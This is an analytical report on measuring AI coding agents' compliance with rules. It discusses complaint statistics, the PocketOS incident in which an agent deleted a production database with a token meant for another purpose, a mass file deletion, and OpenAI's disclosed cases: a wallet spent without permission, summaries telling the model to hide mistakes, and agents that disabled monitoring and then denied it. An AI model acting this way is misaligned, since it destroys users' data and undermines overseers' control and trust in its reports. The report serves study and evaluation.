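| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan | 763 | 11.5% |
| Acted outside the scope of the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Under-asked before a consequential action | 276 | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a safety or security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Over-asked | 81 | 1.2% |

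The 4.2% is a share of complaints, not of runs, and nobody knows how many runs the users started or how many of those required a question. Like the shares of flagged sessions in Anthropic's data, it also depends on how many other complaints are in the total. If the largest category, agents that keep running without making progress, doubled from 1,017 passages, the share for under-asking would fall to 3.6% even if agents asked as often as before.

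Complaints about under-asking outnumber those about over-asking by more than three to one, but this doesn't show which is more common, because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a needless question. The model that labeled the posts also missed some failures. On a test sample of 95 posts, 95% of its labels were correct on average across categories, but it found only 66% of the failures. The researchers chose most of that sample from posts the model had already flagged, so the model may have missed a larger share of failures in the full collection.

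Mittal and colleagues tested whether Reddit reports reflect users' experience by surveying 73 regular users of agents. Each participant read scenarios for five of the failure categories and said whether they had experienced each failure. The ranking of failures on Reddit had almost no correlation with the ranking by participants' experience (0.03). Excessive flattery or apology made up only 1.3% of the Reddit passages, but 13 of the 16 participants asked about it had experienced it. Participants rated the more severe failures as harder to notice, so user reports may miss some of the most severe violations.

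### Did the rules make a difference?

Even a complete log of work done under a rule can't show what would have happened without it. After Bashi AI began working under its approval rule, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours, and reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of pull requests, up from 2.7%. In the same weeks, the team also started merging changes one at a time, reorganized its tests and cleared a large backlog, so Manji draws no conclusion about what caused the increases.

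*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* has the same limitation. The second agent always had a list of permitted files, so the logs can't show whether it would have kept to those files without the list. Qu and colleagues' experiment with and without a consent text makes it plausible that the list helped.

A team with several similar projects could get better evidence by introducing a rule in a randomly chosen half of them and using the database's own log to count production changes in both halves. The count would also show how often the agents had a chance to break the rule.

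To estimate unrecorded violations, the team could closely investigate a random sample of runs with no logged violations. Suppose it checks 50 of 1,000 such runs and finds violations in two. The best estimate is that 40 of the 1,000 contain a violation, but the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 137. The investigators would need evidence from outside the log, such as database backups and the memories of the people involved, to find violations that were never logged.

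## Incident reports

Incident reports describe runs that went visibly wrong, whereas logs from working teams mostly contain ordinary runs. The reports often give the exact command and the damage, so a reader can examine what the agent did, what could have blocked it and whether any person made a decision. But the people who write them often have a stake in who gets blamed.

### The PocketOS deletion

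On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage their bookings. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Cursor, a code editor with its own agent harness. Most of the public information comes from a post by the company's founder, Jer Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane gives this sequence:

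1. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tries out changes before they go live.
2. It came across a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting provider Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
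4. It sent Railway a single delete request with that token. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, confirms that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's API deleted the volume immediately. A person who deleted a volume through the dashboard instead had 48 hours to undo it. This difference predated the incident. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explains it to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April.

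The two accounts also disagree about token permissions and backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access and that the backups were deleted along with the volume. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, although Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious, and the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion, when the newest backup the company could use was three months old. Railway later recovered the data, so anyone who classified the incident from Crane's post alone would have wrongly recorded the loss as permanent.

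News coverage adds little independent evidence. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* attributes its account of the deletion to Crane, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists three reports of the case but still uses "reportedly" when describing the deletion. Railway's confirmation is stronger evidence than further articles based on the same post.

### Conduct, enforcement and decision at PocketOS

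The post doesn't make clear which written rule the agent broke. Crane says that the project had explicit safety rules but doesn't publish them. The most relevant rule in the post, which the agent quoted afterwards, forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git manages a project's version history, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so a program that checked this rule literally would not flag the deletion.

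The case that the agent exceeded its scope is stronger. Crane says that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and that it used a token Crane had created for another purpose. That makes the deletion unauthorized even if no written rule mentioned volumes. Abdelwahab also writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but Railway probably knows this only from Crane.

Nothing outside the agent stopped the request. A token limited to the staging environment couldn't have deleted a production volume, and a delay would have let PocketOS undo the deletion. Cursor's part is less clear. Crane points out that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands, but doesn't say whether it was set to run commands without asking for approval.

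As far as Crane's account shows, no person decided to delete the volume. Crane chose to store the token but didn't know it could delete volumes, so storing it can't count as permission. If someone turned out to have clicked "approve" on a prompt from Cursor, the failure would include a careless approval, which the company would also need to fix.

Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent by text message. An agent could easily pass a check that only requires the volume's name. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. PocketOS could now recover its data if someone noticed the deletion in time, but an agent could still request the deletion without human approval.

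### The 48,218 deleted files

A case from September 2026 looks similar but has a different cause. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer gave Claude Code eleven repair jobs on software for analyzing stock-options data. The agent was supposed to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten jobs went well, and the last involved replacing an old test copy of the project with a fresh one.

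The old copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another folder. These pointed to the live files. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the agent wrote a script to delete the old copy and designed it not to follow symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer. Junctions are not symbolic links, so the script followed them. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, of which 48,218 were live. It also destroyed the local git repository's history, from which many of them might have been restored.

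The developer had said to leave the live files alone, but the agent's script deleted them. A program that compared the files before and after would correctly report a violation. But the agent had permission to delete the old test copy, and its script apparently included a precaution against deleting the live files. Nothing in the reports suggests that the agent skipped a required question or made a decision that belonged to the developer.

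One way to tell a technical error from a broken authority rule is to suppose the agent's assumptions about the system had been correct. If the script had handled junctions properly, it would have deleted only the old test copy, as intended. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Even if it had been right, it would still have deleted a volume nobody had asked it to delete, using a token meant for web domains.

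The distinction affects which safeguards would help. An approval gate probably wouldn't have saved the 48,218 files, because a developer asked to approve "delete the old test copy" would have said yes. Listing the files before deleting them, or blocking the script from writing outside the test folder, would have worked better. At PocketOS, if the agent had needed approval to delete a volume, someone would at least have known that it was about to do something unexpected.

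This classification is tentative because the news reports rely on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. The script would be the best evidence of whether the agent tried to avoid the live files.

### OpenAI's disclosures

Companies that develop agents have more complete records than most users do. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* that it would regularly report cases of its models behaving in unexpected or concerning ways, and it published six reports. By 16 October, its disclosure page had 19 reports, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

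IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked an unreleased model for the names of lakes above a certain size. The model found the correct answer, but the instructions called for a source it could cite from the browser. It uploaded its own file to the internet to cite as the source, without asking the user.

In another incident, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. Forlini reports that the model's written reasoning first questioned whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". This suggests that the model noticed the limit before it spent the funds.

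Both cases count as unauthorized actions, but neither shows how a released coding agent behaves in a company's repository. Many of OpenAI's reports concern training, testing or unreleased models. OpenAI didn't discover the 26 June payment until September, which shows that violations can go unnoticed for months even at a company that looks for them. A team relying on Claude Code's transcripts, which are kept for 30 days, would have had no record left to investigate by then.

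### Why a confession is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent to explain the PocketOS deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking, that it should have asked first, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this reply as an admission on the record. In *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, Landymore cautions that Crane's account isn't wholly reliable because it relies heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis.

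A language model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. By the time Crane asked, the conversation probably included the rules, the delete command and the news that production data was gone. An apology that lists broken rules fits that context well, but nothing in the process checks the explanation against what led the model to issue the command. The reply also lists the rule about git commands as broken, although the wording of that rule doesn't cover the deletion.

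The agent wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation or verified where else the volume was in use. Both statements could be checked against the run record, but its claim to have believed that the deletion would affect only staging could not.

A team could test how much an agent's confession adds to the transcript by giving the transcript to a different model and asking it to answer as the agent. If that model, which deleted nothing, wrote an equally convincing confession, the team would learn no more about the agent's reasons from the original confession than from the transcript.

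According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), some OpenAI agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied doing so.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts, as in the wallet case, is better evidence because it isn't a response to an accusation. It may still be incomplete. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites work by Anthropic and OpenAI suggesting that future models may learn to leave out or hide parts of their reasoning.

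After deleting the 48,218 files, Claude Code told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. If a protocol requires agents to report damage promptly, that message counts as a report, but evidence of what the damage was has to come from the file system.

### What incidents can't show

One confirmed incident proves that a kind of failure can happen, and it can reveal that a safeguard was missing. Both are useful to a team with a similar setup. Incidents say very little about how often agents break a rule, because the number of published cases depends on much more than the agents' conduct:

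```
expected reports = triggered runs × violation rate
                   × share noticed × share published
```

Suppose Agent E reaches an approval gate in a million runs and skips it in 0.1% of them, while Agent F reaches it in 10,000 runs and skips it in 10%. Each has 1,000 violations. If people notice and publish 1% of them, each agent will have ten public incidents, although F is a hundred times more likely to skip the gate.

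Differences in what companies publish can be just as misleading. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from a group that tests AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Of the 24 that came from public documents, 21 were in Anthropic's reports on its own models and three were in an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes more about its failures will fill more of such a list, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's models are seven times worse. The group also chose 18 cases from its own tests because it found them especially interesting, and it acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more serious cases.

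OpenAI's reports aren't a representative sample either. The company prioritizes new mechanisms, changes in known behavior and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, so repeat cases of a familiar failure may never appear. It has said the reports shouldn't be read as a measure of how often such behavior occurs, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

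One of the reports allows a rough comparison between models because OpenAI gave rates. Models working on long tasks write summaries so they can continue later, and some of these summaries contained instructions to hide mistakes or misbehavior from the user. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* reports that OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of monitored summaries while training GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27% while training GPT-6 Astra. The newer model probably did it less often, assuming the monitoring worked equally well on both models and their tasks were similar. These figures are shares of summaries, so they aren't conformance rates.

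### What an incident record should contain

There is no industry-wide standard for such reports, as OpenAI noted when it announced its framework. The table lists what a tester would need to reach a verdict and how much of that information is public for PocketOS.

| The record should contain | Public information about PocketOS |
|---|---|
| The user's instruction and the exact text of every rule in force | The task was "routine"; the project's rules are unpublished |
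| The model, the harness and their permission settings | Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor; settings not given |
| Commands and results with times, from a log the agent can't edit | One command, without the steps before it |
| What the agent could access, and how it got that access | A token with account-wide access, from an unrelated file |
| Every request for approval and its answer, including who answered and for what exact action | None mentioned |
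| The harm, with later corrections | Production data deleted, later recovered |
| How many similar runs reached the same decision without a violation | Not given |
| Who wrote the record, and what is still unknown | The founder and the hosting provider, who disagree on some points |

The record can also include the agent's explanation, if it is labeled as the agent's statement and kept separate from the log. The same applies to flags from automated monitoring. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that a flag shows only that someone should review the agent's actions, not that the agent went against its instructions.

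Teams should also record violations that did no damage. In October 2026, three US government agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during AI training and testing. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's controls, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. That threshold may be sensible for deciding when to raise an alarm, but it is too high for measuring conformance, because harmless overreach is also a violation.

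A team with a complete record of an incident can turn it into a test, as AuthorizationBench did with 44 documented cases. A PocketOS test would need a repair task in a staging environment, a mismatched credential, an overly powerful token in an unrelated file, and a simulated user who answers questions. The team could run it 100 times with a rule that covers only git commands and 100 times with one that covers every destructive action. The results would show how often this agent deletes the volume in this situation and whether the rule's narrow wording affects that rate.
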